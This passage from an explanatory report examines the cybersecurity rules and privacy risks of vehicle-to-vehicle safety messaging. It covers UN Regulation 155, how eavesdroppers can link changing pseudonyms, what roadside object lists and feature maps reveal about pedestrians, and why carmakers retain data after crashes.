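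UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, helps to define what a maker should have considered. The maker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and must assess the risks to each vehicle type. The regulation's list of threats includes malicious V2X messages and a single attacker posing as many vehicles. Its main remedy for false messages is to verify their authenticity and integrity, which does not stop an approved car from fabricating data. A maker could therefore gain approval and still lose in court, because meeting a safety rule doesn't by itself prove that a product is free of defects.

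Regulation 155 covers vehicles but not roadside units. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for other connected products, but most of these requirements don't apply until December 2027.

### What the messages reveal

Cars broadcast safety messages without encryption, because any car nearby has to be able to read them. A receiver with a range of 800 m could cover about 2 km² in open country. Covering a town of 100 km² would take more than 50 receivers, because buildings block some of the signal.

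Changing pseudonym certificates protects drivers' privacy less than it seems to. A car that travels at 14 m/s and sends ten messages a second moves 1.4 m between messages, so a new pseudonym appears 1.4 m from where the old one vanished, with the same speed, heading and vehicle size. An eavesdropper can link the two unless a similar car is very close. Staying silent for three seconds would hide the car for 42 m and let it mix with others in dense traffic, but it would also make the car invisible to others that rely on its messages.

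A location trace that runs from the same house to the same workplace every morning can identify the driver without a name. European data protection authorities concluded in 2017 that these broadcasts are personal data. Volkswagen requires the main user to activate the function, which gives drivers a choice but leaves fewer cars to exchange data with.

People outside the cars have no such choice. An object list gives a pedestrian's position and speed at a particular time. It doesn't contain her name, but a roadside unit outside a clinic could record everyone who enters. Feature maps may reveal more. Anyone who has the encoder can run it on their own recordings and train a second network to turn features back into images or lidar points. Lidar features would mainly give shapes, while camera features might also preserve colour and parts of signs or clothing. Heavy compression removes some of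 this detail. The HeteroPROMPT results showed that features can also be used to identify the type of network that produced them.

China has begun to regulate traffic data collected at the roadside. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a standard for testing how well operators remove sensitive details from this data. The standard was published in November 2026 and is due to take effect in February 2027.

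The carmaker may be a bigger risk than an eavesdropper, because it can collect data over the mobile network from every car it sells. In October 2026, General Motors agreed to pay $232.75 million in settlements over selling data from connected cars (Auto Connected Car News, 2026).

Liability claims are another reason to keep data. To settle a claim over the steam cloud crash, investigators would need the messages that car B received, and the authorities would have to link car A's pseudonym to its owner. A carmaker that stored every message would also store the movements of everyone its cars passed. Storing only the seconds around a crash would limit this. New cars in the EU already carry a recorder that stores speed and braking for those seconds, but it doesn't have to record messages from other vehicles.
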